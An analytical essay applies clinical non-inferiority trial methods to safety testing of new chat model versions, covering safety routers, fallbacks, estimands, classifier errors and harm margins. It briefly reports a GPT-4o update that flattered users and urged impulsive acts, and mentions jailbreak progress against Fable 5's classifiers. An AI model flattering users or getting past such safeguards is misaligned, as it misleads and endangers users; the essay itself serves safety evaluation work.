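False alarms also lower adherence in practice. The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier removed most biology fallbacks, so Fable's adherence must have risen. But r may have risen little, because Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use research, so the questions that went back to Fable were mostly those the company considered least dangerous. If everyday health questions carry some of the excess harm, for instance through bad medical advice, r would have risen as well.

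The value of r can be higher for users than for messages because the harm rate counts each user once, however many harmful replies they receive. If a new version would give one person ten harmful replies, and each had an independent 20% chance of getting past the router, that person would have an 89% chance of receiving at least one. The value of 0.2 in the example therefore depends on the new version giving few users more than one harmful reply. A lasting fallback removes much of this increase in r, because once the router catches one message, the rest of the conversation also moves off the new version.

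### Why more users make the wrong answer surer

Enlarging the test, the usual remedy for an unreliable result, makes the problem worse here. In the targeted example, quadrupling the number of users raises the unacceptable version's chance of passing from 62% to about 99.5%.

The sample size affects only the width of the confidence interval, which is centred, on average, on the ITT effect. In this example the ITT effect is 0.03 points, while the true excess is 0.15 points, which is outside the 0.10-point margin. In a small test the interval is wide and often extends past 0.10, in which case the version fails by chance. As the test grows, the interval narrows around 0.03 and the version passes more often. With 10 million users per group, even a version that would raise the harm rate from 1% to 1.4% if it answered everything would pass more than 99% of the time.

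*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) shows that including users the new version can't affect dilutes the measured effect and adds noise. Including messages it can't affect does the same. A larger sample reduces the noise but not the dilution.

Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, found a similar problem when they simulated a ride-hailing company choosing which city zones should get driver incentives. The zones with the longest waits could lose no more than a set number of trips, a limit they describe as a non-inferiority margin. The logs rarely contain the exact combination of zones the company wants to try, so the analyst has to extrapolate from similar ones, which introduces bias. Intervals that allowed only for sampling noise covered the truth less than 95% of the time for every such estimator they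 tested. In one scenario, a rule that relied on the point estimates exceeded the margin in 16% of its choices. Kim and colleagues' own method, which subtracts a bound on the bias before checking the margin, exceeded it in 2 of 3,571 choices but made no choice in about a quarter of the runs.

Their bias comes from extrapolation rather than rerouting, so the numbers don't apply here, but the remedy can be adapted. A developer who could defend a lower bound on r could compare the confidence interval with M times that bound. In the targeted example, this would lower the limit from 0.10 to 0.02 points and require 25 times as many users, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the margin. Statisticians also have estimators that try to undo the weakening directly, but these require a similar increase in sample size.

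### What simulated and real clinical trials show

Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials*, used simulations to measure how far non-adherence weakens a non-inferiority test. They modeled a trial comparing a short course of antibiotics for pneumonia with a course whose length the doctor decides. They set the failure rate at 40% and the margin at 10 percentage points, which required 505 patients per group for 90% power. To count false passes, they made the new treatment worse by exactly 10 points, so it should have passed 2.5% of the time. They then varied adherence from 60% to 100% and ran 1,000 simulated trials for each scenario.

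They tried 18 patterns of non-adherence, which combined three choices:

- The patients who strayed were in the new-treatment group, the control group or both.
- They received either the other group's treatment or a third treatment worse than both.
- Their reasons for straying were unrelated to their prospects, or were related in one of two directions.

When patients crossed over to the other group's treatment, false passes rose to as much as 10% at 90% adherence.

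That is worse than the 5.1% in the table above for r = 0.9 because r is 0.8 here. If 10% of patients in each group cross over, 90% of the new-treatment group and 10% of the control group receive the new treatment, a difference of 0.8. For r = 0.8 the formula gives 9.5%, which agrees with the figure for the antibiotics trial. The trial doesn't have to resemble a chat product for the figures to match. The pass probability depends only on r, the true excess and the margin's width in standard errors, which is 3.24 in both tests because both have 90% power.

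If those who stray in both groups go to the same third treatment instead, 90% of one group and none of the other receives the new treatment, so r = 0.9. An adherence figure of 90% can therefore mean r = 0.8 or r = 0.9, depending on where the other 10% went. A fallback to the other version in the test reduces the contrast twice as much as a fallback to a third model, and it can be harder to notice. If a router sends the control group's sensitive messages to the new version, as ChatGPT's could have done with GPT-5 Instant, adherence in the new version's group can be perfect even though a(x) is zero for those messages.

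Mo and colleagues' worst case at 90% adherence is mild compared with the targeted example at 96%. Their result fits an r of 0.8, which is expected if the treatment's effect was unrelated to who adhered.

*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of two ways of treating rheumatoid arthritis. Patients either stayed on their full dose or reduced it when their disease was quiet. The margin was 20 percentage points on the share of patients with a major flare. In the full-dose group, 9 of 59 patients reduced their dose anyway. In the reduction group, 45 of 121 stayed on the full dose because their disease was poorly controlled. So 63% of the reduction group and 15% of the full-dose group reduced their dose, a gap of about 48 points. Even with no covariance, the 20-point margin would have allowed a 42-point effect from actually reducing the dose.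 The covariance was probably unfavourable too, because the patients who stayed on the full dose were likely the ones whom a reduction would have hurt most. By keeping them on it, their doctors did what a safety router does. The trial's conclusion was that dose reduction was non-inferior, and its ITT analysis supported this.

Such trials are common. In the same article, Mo and colleagues reviewed 100 non-inferiority trials that five leading medical journals published between January 2017 and May 2019. ITT was the primary analysis in 82 of them. Of the 95 trials that described how patients departed from their assigned treatment, 55 had some who switched to the other group's treatment. More than a tenth of participants didn't adhere in 38 of the 100 trials. Eighty-six of the trials concluded that the new treatment was non-inferior. We can't tell from the review how many of those conclusions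 were wrong, and the pass rate would also be high if investigators mostly tested treatments they had good reason to trust.

### When the ITT comparison exaggerates harm

Non-adherence made the inferior treatment more likely to pass in 15 of the 18 simulated patterns. It made passing less likely in the other three because patients strayed only from the new treatment and ended up on something worse than either treatment in the trial.

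The equivalent for a chat product is a poor fallback model that only the new version's group uses. Suppose that the new version is exactly as safe as the old one, but its router sends a message from 4% of users to the fallback, which raises the share of those users who are harmed by 3 percentage points compared with the old version. This adds 0.04 × 0.03, or 0.12 percentage points, to the ITT effect, and this equally safe version would then pass only about one test in 200.

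A fallback used only in the new group can also hide harm, and this may be the more likely case, since developers choose fallback models to be safe. Suppose the version with an excess of 0.15 points, all on sensitive messages, has a router that catches 80% of those messages, and the old group has no such router. The messages it misses add 0.03 points. If 4% of users get the fallback, and it harms 1 percentage point fewer of them than the old version would have, it subtracts 0.04 points. The new group then has slightly fewer harmed users than the old group, and r is negative. The new model with its router and fallback causes less harm than the old version, even though the new model alone causes more. Whether passing it is a mistake depends on whether the release decision is about the model alone or the model with its router and fallback.

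Anthropic's fallbacks could produce either result, depending on the comparison. In a test of Fable 5 against Opus 4.8, the old version would answer any cybersecurity request that fell back to Opus 4.8, so the fallback would only reduce the difference between the groups. In a test against Opus 5, the same fallback would introduce a third model. If Opus 5 answered such requests itself in the control group, the sign of the extra term would depend on whether Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 handled them more safely.

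The comparison can exaggerate harm even when both groups use the same fallback equally often, if the new version is better on the rerouted messages and worse on the rest. Suppose the new version adds 0.12 points of harm on ordinary messages and removes 0.08 points on sensitive ones, for a true excess of 0.04 points, well within the margin. If the router sends every sensitive message in both groups to the fallback, the data exclude the improvement and the ITT effect is 0.12 points, three times the true excess. A version trained mainly to handle distress better, as the October 2025 version of GPT-5 was, could fail a safety test because the fallback answered the messages on which the new version had improved.

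## Choose which effect the release decision needs

In the example of a router that catches 80% of sensitive messages, the ITT effect was 0.03 percentage points of added harm, but the new version would have added 0.15 points if it had answered every message. With a margin of 0.10 points, the release passes on the ITT effect and fails on the effect of the new version alone. Both figures are correct, but the ITT effect is for a product whose router keeps most sensitive messages away from the new version. The developer has to decide before the test which effect the release depends on.

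Drug regulators have the same problem when patients stop a treatment or add another one. Their shared framework is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical guidelines. The addendum tells investigators to write down an estimand, a precise description of the effect they want to estimate, before they design the trial or choose an analysis. It covers safety as well as efficacy.

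### The parts of an estimand

ICH names four attributes:

- **Treatment:** the conditions being compared, such as the new version with its router and the old version with its router.
- **Population:** the people the question is about, such as everyone who uses the app.
- **Variable:** the outcome for each person, such as whether they received a harmful reply.
- **Population-level summary:** the figure that compares the groups, such as the difference in harm rates.

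The investigators must also decide how to handle each intercurrent event, meaning an event after treatment starts that affects how to interpret the outcome or whether the outcome exists. Some papers, including *Handling intercurrent events and missing data in non-inferiority trials*, count this decision as a fifth attribute. A fallback is an intercurrent event because a harmful reply from the fallback model is little evidence about the assigned version.

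ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. A reply lost to a logging fault is missing data, which the analyst has to allow for. A switch to a fallback model is an intercurrent event. The fallback model's reply is still logged, but someone has to decide what it counts towards.

### Five ways to handle one fallback

Suppose a user assigned to the new version writes about self-harm, and the router passes the message to a fallback model. ICH describes five strategies for handling this kind of event, and each corresponds to a different question about the new version.

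| Strategy | Treatment of the fallback | Question about the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Part of the product | How much does assigning users to it change the share who are harmed, whichever model answers? |
| Hypothetical | Imagined away | How much would that share change if it had answered the message itself? |
| Composite | A bad outcome in itself | How much does it change the share of users who have a harmful reply or a fallback? |
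| While on treatment | The end of the observation | How much does it change the share harmed before their first fallback? |
| Principal stratum | A reason to narrow the population | How much does it change the harm rate among users who would have no fallback on either version? |

The composite strategy suits events that are bad for the person, such as death in a cancer trial. A fallback is often harmless and sometimes protective, so adding it to the harm rate would count inconveniences as injuries. The test would also need many more users. If 4% of users in each group had a fallback and another 1% had a harmful reply, the combined rate would be 5%, and the running example would need about a million users per group instead of 208,000.

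The while-on-treatment strategy can make a version look safer only because its router intervenes sooner. Suppose every message carries the same small risk on both versions, but the new version's router moves every user to the fallback halfway through the test. The new version would appear half as harmful. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, argue that this strategy isn't an estimand, because it specifies which data to use but doesn't define the effect.

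They also object to principal strata because nobody can identify the people in them. A user who had no fallback on the new version might have had one on the old version. ICH warns against comparing the users who avoided the event in each group, since they may be different kinds of people. Principal strata are also a problem for safety tests because the users who would never trigger a safety router are probably those at least risk.

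The treatment policy and hypothetical strategies are the serious candidates. The treatment policy strategy gives the ITT effect, which correctly measures the effect of assignment even when people don't adhere. Hernán and colleagues therefore reject the common complaint that non-adherence makes it "biased". It is too small only as an estimate of what the effect would be if everyone followed the protocol.

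Whether someone has followed the protocol depends on how the investigators define the treatment. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, patients are supposed to take the drug semaglutide but stop if they have serious adverse events. A patient who stops because of such an event has followed the protocol, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. Similarly, if the treatment is "the new version with its safety router", the router can move a message to another version without departing from the protocol. If the treatment is just "the new version", that move is a departure.

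A hypothetical strategy needs an equally careful definition. ICH points out that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. Similarly, "if there were no fallback" could mean that the developer had turned off the router or that users had sent no sensitive messages. Only the scenario with the router off shows how the new version handles sensitive messages.

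### Separate events that will end with the test

ICH cautions that the treatment policy strategy can make groups look alike in a non-inferiority trial, but it offers little advice on what to do instead. In *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non-Inferiority Trials*, Morgan, White and colleagues (2025) argue that "trial-specific" events, which happen during the trial but would not happen in practice, threaten a trial's validity because they make the treatments look more similar than they will be once doctors use them. They argue that non-adherence is not itself a threat, because patients also skip and change treatments in ordinary care.

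Morgan and colleagues give several causes of such events. A trial may be badly run, or doctors may depart from the protocol more often during a trial because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, lockdowns interrupted treatment in many trials in ways investigators did not expect to recur. Access to an AI product was also interrupted when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users from June 12 to July 1, 2026, after the US government applied export controls to it.

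Their recommendation depends on whether investigators can recognise the trial-specific events:

- If there are none, define one estimand according to what matters in practice.
- If there are some and they are recognisable, define one estimand with a hypothetical strategy for those events. Handle the other events according to what matters in practice.
- If there may be some but nobody can tell which they are, define two estimands. The main one treats every event as if it would also happen in practice. The second uses a hypothetical strategy for every event that might be trial-specific. The new treatment should normally pass on both.

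Morgan and colleagues allow an exception to the last rule when passing on both estimands would require an impractically large trial. Investigators can then test only the main estimand and check that the estimate for the second is not too different.

The same distinction matters for a model version. Suppose a new version has a true excess of 0.12 points, which exceeds the margin. During the test, a server shortage sends 15% of its group's messages to the old version, and 5% of its users switch back for good. If neither event is related to message content, the new version writes about 81% of its group's replies, and the ITT effect is about 0.097 points, just inside the margin. That effect is accurate for the test conditions, but after the release the developer adds servers and retires the old version, and the excess rises to 0.12 points.

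| Event during the test | Will it continue after release? | Handling in the main estimand |
|---|---|---|
| A user switches back to an old version that is about to retire | No | Hypothetical: the menu does not offer the old version |
| The new version runs out of capacity during the staged rollout | No, once there are enough servers | Hypothetical: there are enough servers |
| A permanent safety router moves a sensitive message | Yes | Treatment policy |
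| A permanent usage limit moves a heavy user to a smaller model | Yes | Treatment policy |
| A user picks a different model that will stay on the menu | Perhaps; some users may only need time to get used to the new version | Treatment policy, with a second, hypothetical estimand |
| A safety router that the developer plans to loosen moves a message | Only in part | Hypothetical: the router has its planned settings |
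| The API refuses a request because the customer set up no fallback | Yes, but only in the API | Treatment policy, in a separate estimand for the API |

A developer can often prevent the test-specific events by, for example, hiding the other group's version from the menu and reserving enough servers for the experiment. This makes the test more realistic, because those events will end with the test. However, ICH warns that preventing events that would normally occur in practice makes a trial less realistic.

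It is most important to prevent the control group from falling back to the new version, because no choice of estimand fully corrects for this. *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies* (Fleming, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar flaw in cancer trials that give control patients the experimental drug once their disease progresses. It cites the PI3K inhibitors, cancer drugs that did well on earlier measures before evidence emerged that they might shorten survival. If the new version answers the control group's sensitive messages, there is nothing to compare its replies with, so the developer should send those messages to a third model.

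### Hard cases: slow retirements, looser routers and the API

Old versions can remain available after a release. Fable 5.1 has replaced Fable 5, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page says the older model will not retire before June 9, 2027. Users will be able to switch back for months, so Morgan and colleagues' rule would count switching back as part of the product. EMA's draft guideline is stricter and says that investigators should not use a treatment policy strategy when patients switch to the other treatment in the trial. Morgan and colleagues come close to this in a caveat, where they suggest a hypothetical strategy or a smaller margin if a new treatment passes only because most patients switch to a better old one. The stricter rule seems right for model versions, because users of the old version will have to rely on the new one once the old one is retired.

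A developer may keep a safety router permanently but change its settings. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with deliberately cautious classifiers and said at the time that it hoped to narrow them as soon as possible. If the looser settings already exist, the developer can run the experiment with them. Otherwise, it can estimate the effects with today's router and with no router. The effect with a looser router should lie between the two, provided that both groups use the same router and fallback, and that the new version is at least as harmful as the old one on every type of message the router moves.

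In the example of the router that catches 80% of sensitive messages, the excess in the product is 0.03 points. It rises to 0.09 points if the router catches only 40%, and exceeds the 0.10-point margin if the router catches less than a third. A developer who knows this can avoid loosening the router so far that the safety result no longer holds.

In the API, a flagged message may get a refusal where the app would give a reply from an Opus model. Even a customer who has set up a fallback may get a refusal, because Anthropic's API doesn't try the fallback model if it is overloaded. A refusal may prevent a harmful answer or leave a person in distress without an answer. API users also differ from app users because they come through other companies' products. An estimate from the app therefore doesn't apply to the API, which needs its own estimand.

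### The effect of the product and the effect of the model

After accounting for the test-specific events, the developer still has to decide how to treat the permanent safety router. The developer can estimate the effect of the product with the router in place, or the effect of the model as if there were no router.

Fleming and colleagues, three of whom work at the FDA, make a strong case for measuring the product. They want a trial to show what happens when doctors prescribe a treatment under realistic conditions, including patients' usual adherence and use of rescue medication. For the main analysis, they favour the treatment policy strategy, sometimes with a composite outcome. They object that the alternatives often use events after randomisation to exclude information about participants, so a difference between the groups may no longer be due to the treatment.

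Much of this applies to a chat product. People will use the new version with its safeguards, and a good router makes the product safer. Random assignment also lets a developer estimate the product's effect directly, whereas estimating the model's effect requires assumptions about replies that the new version never wrote. A developer could observe those replies by turning off the router for some users, but that would expose people in distress to the risk the router is meant to reduce.

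The case for measuring the model is that routers change, fail and differ between products. Anthropic has revised Fable 5's classifiers and moved its biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. People also look for ways around the classifiers. In a brief test before Fable 5 launched, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards on many kinds of request. In June, Anthropic (2026) responded to a report of a narrower bypass, which had given access only to routine defensive work. When a router misses a message, the user gets the response the model would give without the router.

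A measurement of the product can also go out of date when the model has not changed. Mütze, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026) show this in *Estimands and the Choice of Non-Inferiority Margin under ICH E9(R1)* by simulating 150,000 patients on a weight-loss drug and 150,000 on placebo. After an intercurrent event, patients on the drug did no better than patients on placebo. The drug's treatment policy effect was therefore smaller when the event was more common, although the drug did not change.

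Hernán and colleagues criticise many hypothetical estimands as impractical, because no doctor would withhold rescue medication from a patient who needs it. This objection is weaker for AI models, because developers do release the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5 to selected organisations as Mythos 5, without Fable 5's safety classifiers. It also planned to give some biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. For these customers, at least part of the hypothetical scenario is real. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and, because both products use the same model, inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly.

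Switching off the fallback is not enough to measure the model alone. UK AISI's Inspect tool runs Fable 5 without a fallback unless the evaluator specifies one, but the classifiers stay on and a flagged request ends in a refusal. The evaluator therefore measures Fable 5 with its classifiers, a third effect that differs from both the model alone and the product in Anthropic's app.

The release decision should depend primarily on the product's effect, because it describes what will happen to users if the safeguards work as planned. The developer should also define the model's effect as a second estimand and say in advance how it will influence the decision, as EMA expects for supplementary estimands. If the product passes the non-inferiority test but the model fails it, the release is safe only while the router keeps working.

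The model's effect deserves more weight when the fallback is the old version, as it would be for cybersecurity requests in a test of Fable 5 against Opus 4.8. EMA's draft would not allow a treatment policy strategy for this switch, even though the router is permanent. The product's effect would still be accurate, but it would depend on keeping an old model available indefinitely. The developer should therefore require the new version to pass on both estimands.

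### Count the rerouting that the new version causes

The new version's own behaviour causes some rerouting. A classifier may stop a reply partway through because the model has started to write something dangerous, or users may leave the version because its answers upset them. Both kinds of rerouting are evidence about the version's safety, and a treatment policy analysis of harmful replies alone would miss this evidence.

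Suppose a classifier stops at least one reply for 0.1% of users on the old version and 0.3% on the new one, always before the user sees anything harmful. The two versions could then have identical harm rates. But in the running example, the classifier would have stopped replies for 208 users of the old version and 624 users of the new one, a difference far too large to be chance. The new version generates dangerous replies for three times as many users, and the product is safe only because the classifier catches them.

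The developer should therefore report this rerouting as a separate outcome. ICH recommends something similar for treatment policy estimands. For example, a trial can compare the share of patients in each group who needed additional medication, alongside the effect on symptoms. ICH also asks for the number and timing of each intercurrent event by group. EMA wants investigators to write down before the trial what pattern they expect, so that they can recognise departures from it.

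The comparison is fair only if the same classifier checks both groups' replies. A stricter classifier on the new version would stop more replies even if the model were no worse. If the user saw part of a reply before the classifier stopped it, that part should count towards the harm rate like any other reply.

Users who leave the product altogether can't receive any more harmful replies, so a version that drives people away may have a lower harm rate. Hernán and colleagues call an event that rules out the outcome a competing event, and one of their options is to count the outcome as absent for anyone who has the competing event. The harm rate does this automatically, so the developer should also report the share of users who left.

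### An estimand for the running example

An estimand can combine strategies, and *Dealing with multiple intercurrent events using hypothetical and treatment policy strategies simultaneously* (2025) examines how to define such combinations formally. Mütze and colleagues give an example for an imagined trial of a weight-loss drug. Their estimand compares patients' weight whether or not they stopped treatment, and as if no other anti-obesity treatments were available.

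The invented chat product has a permanent safety router, too few servers during its rollout, and an old version that will retire at release. Its main question could read:

*Among people who use the app, how many percentage points higher is the share who would receive at least one harmful reply within 14 days on the new version than on the old one, with the release safety router running, enough servers for everyone, and neither group able to select the other's version?*

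| Part of the estimand | Definition |
|---|---|
| Treatment | The new version or the old version, each with the safety router, fallback model and usage limits planned for release |
| Population | Everyone eligible for the new version who sends a message in the app during enrolment; assignment happens at that first message |
| Variable | Whether the user receives at least one harmful reply from any model within 14 days of assignment, including a partial reply shown before a classifier stopped it |
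| Summary | Harm rate on the new version minus harm rate on the old version, in percentage points |
| Safety rerouting and usage limits | Treatment policy: replies from the other model count |
| Capacity fallback | Hypothetical: the assigned version has enough servers |
| Switching between the two versions | Hypothetical: the menu does not offer the other version, and the user stays or leaves as they then would |
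| Switching to a model that will remain available | Treatment policy: replies from that model count |
| Leaving the product | Treatment policy: the user counts as harmed only if a harmful reply came before they left |

Let Y(v) be 1 if a user would receive a harmful reply on version v under these conditions, and 0 if not. The first estimand is E[Y(new)] − E[Y(old)], where E is the average over the population. The second estimand, for the model's effect, is the same difference if the assigned version answered every message, with no rerouting or switching.

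## Choose the harm outcome, the margin and the sample size

The estimand for the hypothetical chat product counts users who receive a harmful reply. The developer still has to decide which replies are harmful, how to find them among millions of others, and how many extra harmed users to tolerate. Choosing the outcome comes before choosing the margin, because a margin is useful only if the test detects the harm.

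### Assay sensitivity

When two drugs do equally well in a trial, either both worked or neither did. FDA guidance therefore requires a non-inferiority trial to have assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference of a specified size if one exists. Even well-run trials can lack it. Trials of treatments for depression, anxiety and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo, so similar results for two such drugs may be no evidence that either works. *Some essential considerations in the design and conduct of non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, Odem-Davis and colleagues, 2011) points out that investigators can rule out the possibility that neither drug worked only if they have reliable evidence of how well the older drug works under the conditions of the new trial.

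Two model versions can have the same measured harm rate because they are equally safe or because the test can't detect the harm. Rerouting can make a test miss harm. A badly chosen outcome can too, even when the assigned version writes every reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a launch that went wrong in this way. An update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's review process at the time had these parts:

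1. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
2. Expert staff spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. Tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress.
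4. Potential frontier models had further tests for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons.
5. A small A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

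The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals. The signals it did have may have made the faulty update look better. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes can reward agreeable answers. The update would probably have passed a non-inferiority test on the share of replies rated thumbs-down.

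OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, based on proxy measures or testers' judgement, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

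### Check the measure on versions known to differ

Drug developers use a safety test that includes a check of its own sensitivity. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat seen on an electrocardiogram, which can lead to dangerous heart rhythms. Investigators usually have to show that a new drug lengthens the interval by less than 10 milliseconds. To show that their study would have detected an effect, they can give some participants a positive control, a drug already known to lengthen the interval, and the study must detect a lengthening in that group (FDA, *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation*, 2022).

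The study should be able to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds, so a positive control with a much larger known effect can leave the study's sensitivity in doubt. Without a positive control, the same result usually supports a weaker conclusion. In that case, if the upper confidence bound is below 10 milliseconds, the FDA considers a true average effect of 20 milliseconds unlikely but is reluctant to conclude that there is no effect.

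A developer can do the same with two model versions already known to differ in safety, using stored conversations so that no user receives the worse version's replies. For sycophancy, OpenAI could compare the withdrawn GPT-4o update with the version before it. For mental health emergencies, it could compare GPT-4o with the original GPT-5, which gave over 25% fewer poor responses according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 then cut undesired responses to difficult mental-health conversations by an estimated 65% in real traffic. If a measure can't distinguish the two versions in a pair, it isn't useful for testing that kind of harm.

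These differences are much larger than the running example's margin, which is a tenth of the old harm rate. The developer can create a difference the size of the margin by mixing the versions. If the better version gives 65% fewer harmful replies, replacing about 5% of its replies with the worse version's raises the harm rate by a tenth. The developer can also copy the experiment's log, insert a known harmful reply into each of 208 users' records (the excess at the margin), and count how many the system finds.

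Such checks cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include. They also test only the measurement, not adherence.

### How classifier errors shrink the difference

Nobody can read every reply in a test of 416,000 people, so an automated classifier has to find the harmful ones. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmed users it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of unharmed users it leaves unflagged. If the true harm rate is p, the share of users flagged is

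p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1).

If the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the first term cancels when the analyst subtracts one group from the other:

observed difference = true difference × (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose Se is 80% and Sp is 99%. A true excess of 0.10 points then appears as 0.079. False alarms also add noise, because the classifier flags 1.79% of the old version's users when only 1% were harmed. With 208,000 users per group and an unadjusted margin, a version whose excess equals M passes about 7% of the time instead of the planned 2.5%. An equally safe version passes 68% of the time instead of 90%. To restore the planned error rates, the developer would need to lower the margin to 0.079 points and enlarge the groups to about 590,000 users each.

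Classifier errors and non-adherence both shrink the observed difference, and their effects multiply. If the share r that survives non-adherence is 0.8, this classifier reduces the observed difference to 0.8 × 0.79, or 63%, of the true one. FDA guidance lists both misclassified outcomes and non-adherence among the faults that can make an inferior drug look non-inferior.

A specificity of 99% per user is harder to reach than it sounds, because a single false alarm counts a user as harmed. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of unharmed users who receive 50 replies each. To keep that share to 1%, it could flag only about 2 in 10,000 harmless replies.

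Human judgement is also imperfect. When clinicians rated difficult mental-health responses for OpenAI, they agreed 71–77% of the time. If each response had a right answer, and each clinician made independent errors equally often in both directions, each clinician would be right 82–87% of the time. A single clinician's ratings would then show only 65–73% of a true difference. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, so agreement on ordinary replies is probably higher.

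The formula fails when the new version's style changes the classifier's error rates. Harmful advice from a warmer or subtler model may be harder to recognise, and a franker model may trigger more false alarms. The table shows the effect in an illustrative case where the new version's true excess is 0.10 points.

| Classifier | Old group flagged | New group flagged | Observed difference (points) |
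|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.00% | 1.10% | +0.10 |
| Se 80% and Sp 99% in both groups | 1.79% | 1.87% | +0.08 |
| Same, but Se 70% for the new version | 1.79% | 1.76% | −0.03 |
| Same, but Sp 98.9% for the new version | 1.79% | 1.97% | +0.18 |

In the third row, the more harmful version looks safer than the old one. In the last row, one extra false alarm per thousand users more than doubles the apparent excess, and a shift that small could make a safe version fail the test.

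For QT studies, the FDA asks for a few skilled readers who do not know which drug each participant took, and for a measurement of how much the readers differ. It also warns that changing the software partway through can distort comparisons over time. A developer should likewise keep the same classifier for the whole test and have people check a random sample of its decisions in each group without knowing which version wrote the reply, though the style may reveal the version. The sample has to include unflagged users, because missed harm can only be found among them. In the running example, reviewers would find only about 20 missed cases among 10,000 unflagged users.

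### Why drug margins do not carry over

In drug trials, the margin is based on the older drug's advantage over a placebo. Investigators estimate that advantage from past trials and usually use the cautious end of its confidence interval. The FDA calls this value M1. A new drug that is worse than the older one by less than M1 is still better than a placebo. Investigators then choose a smaller margin, M2, which is the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept. In past trials, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The margin for comparing reteplase with streptokinase was half of that bound, or 1.05 points.

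M1 has no counterpart in a safety test of a model version. The equivalent of placebo is using no assistant, and a person who uses none receives no harmful replies. Compared with that, the old version only adds harm, so it has no benefit on this outcome for the new version to preserve. The FDA guidance offers no substitute for M1 here because it excludes safety uses.

The version before the old one is a poor substitute for placebo, because the greater the last improvement, the more deterioration the margin would allow. The October 2025 version of GPT-5, for instance, gave 65% fewer undesired responses than its predecessor. If the developer required the next version to keep half of that gain, halving it on a logarithmic scale as the FDA does for risk ratios, undesired responses could rise by 69%.

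The margin therefore has to be set by judgement, as M2 is. As the FDA advises for M2, the margin should be stricter when the harm is irreversible and can be looser when the new treatment has an important advantage. It also helps to express the margin as a number of people. In a product with 100 million users, a margin of 0.10 percentage points means 100,000 more people receiving a harmful reply in a 14-day period. Whoever approves the margin should see that number, together with examples of the harmful replies.

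### The limits for diabetes drugs

The FDA has set numerical limits on harm before. In 2007, an analysis of 42 trials suggested that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attack by 43%. As Mezher (2020), in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*, recounts, the agency responded in 2008 by asking drugmakers to evaluate the cardiovascular risk of new diabetes drugs. A background document from FDA (2018) reproduces the rules. They concern the risk ratio, which is the rate of events such as heart attacks and strokes on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group:

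- Before approval, the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8.
- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3.
- If it was already below 1.3, the company generally needed no further trial.

These limits came from judgement, after most members of an advisory committee had considered an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable. The FDA also said that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. A developer could use the same two steps, with a looser limit for a small release and a stricter one for a full release.

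By 2018, companies had completed eight such trials, and none had found an increase in the main outcome. But in a trial of saxagliptin with 16,492 patients, more people on the drug went to hospital with heart failure, which was not part of that outcome. A harm measure for a chat product can also leave out a harm. For example, a measure based on ratings of individual replies may miss emotional reliance, which can develop over many replies that each look harmless.

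Severe harms need their own outcome and margin, because adding every kind of harm to one total can hide an increase in the severe ones. Suppose that 1% of users receive a mildly harmful reply and 0.01% a severely harmful one. If the new version doubled the rate of severe harm and changed nothing else, the total would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, and the version would pass the running example's test about 83% of the time.

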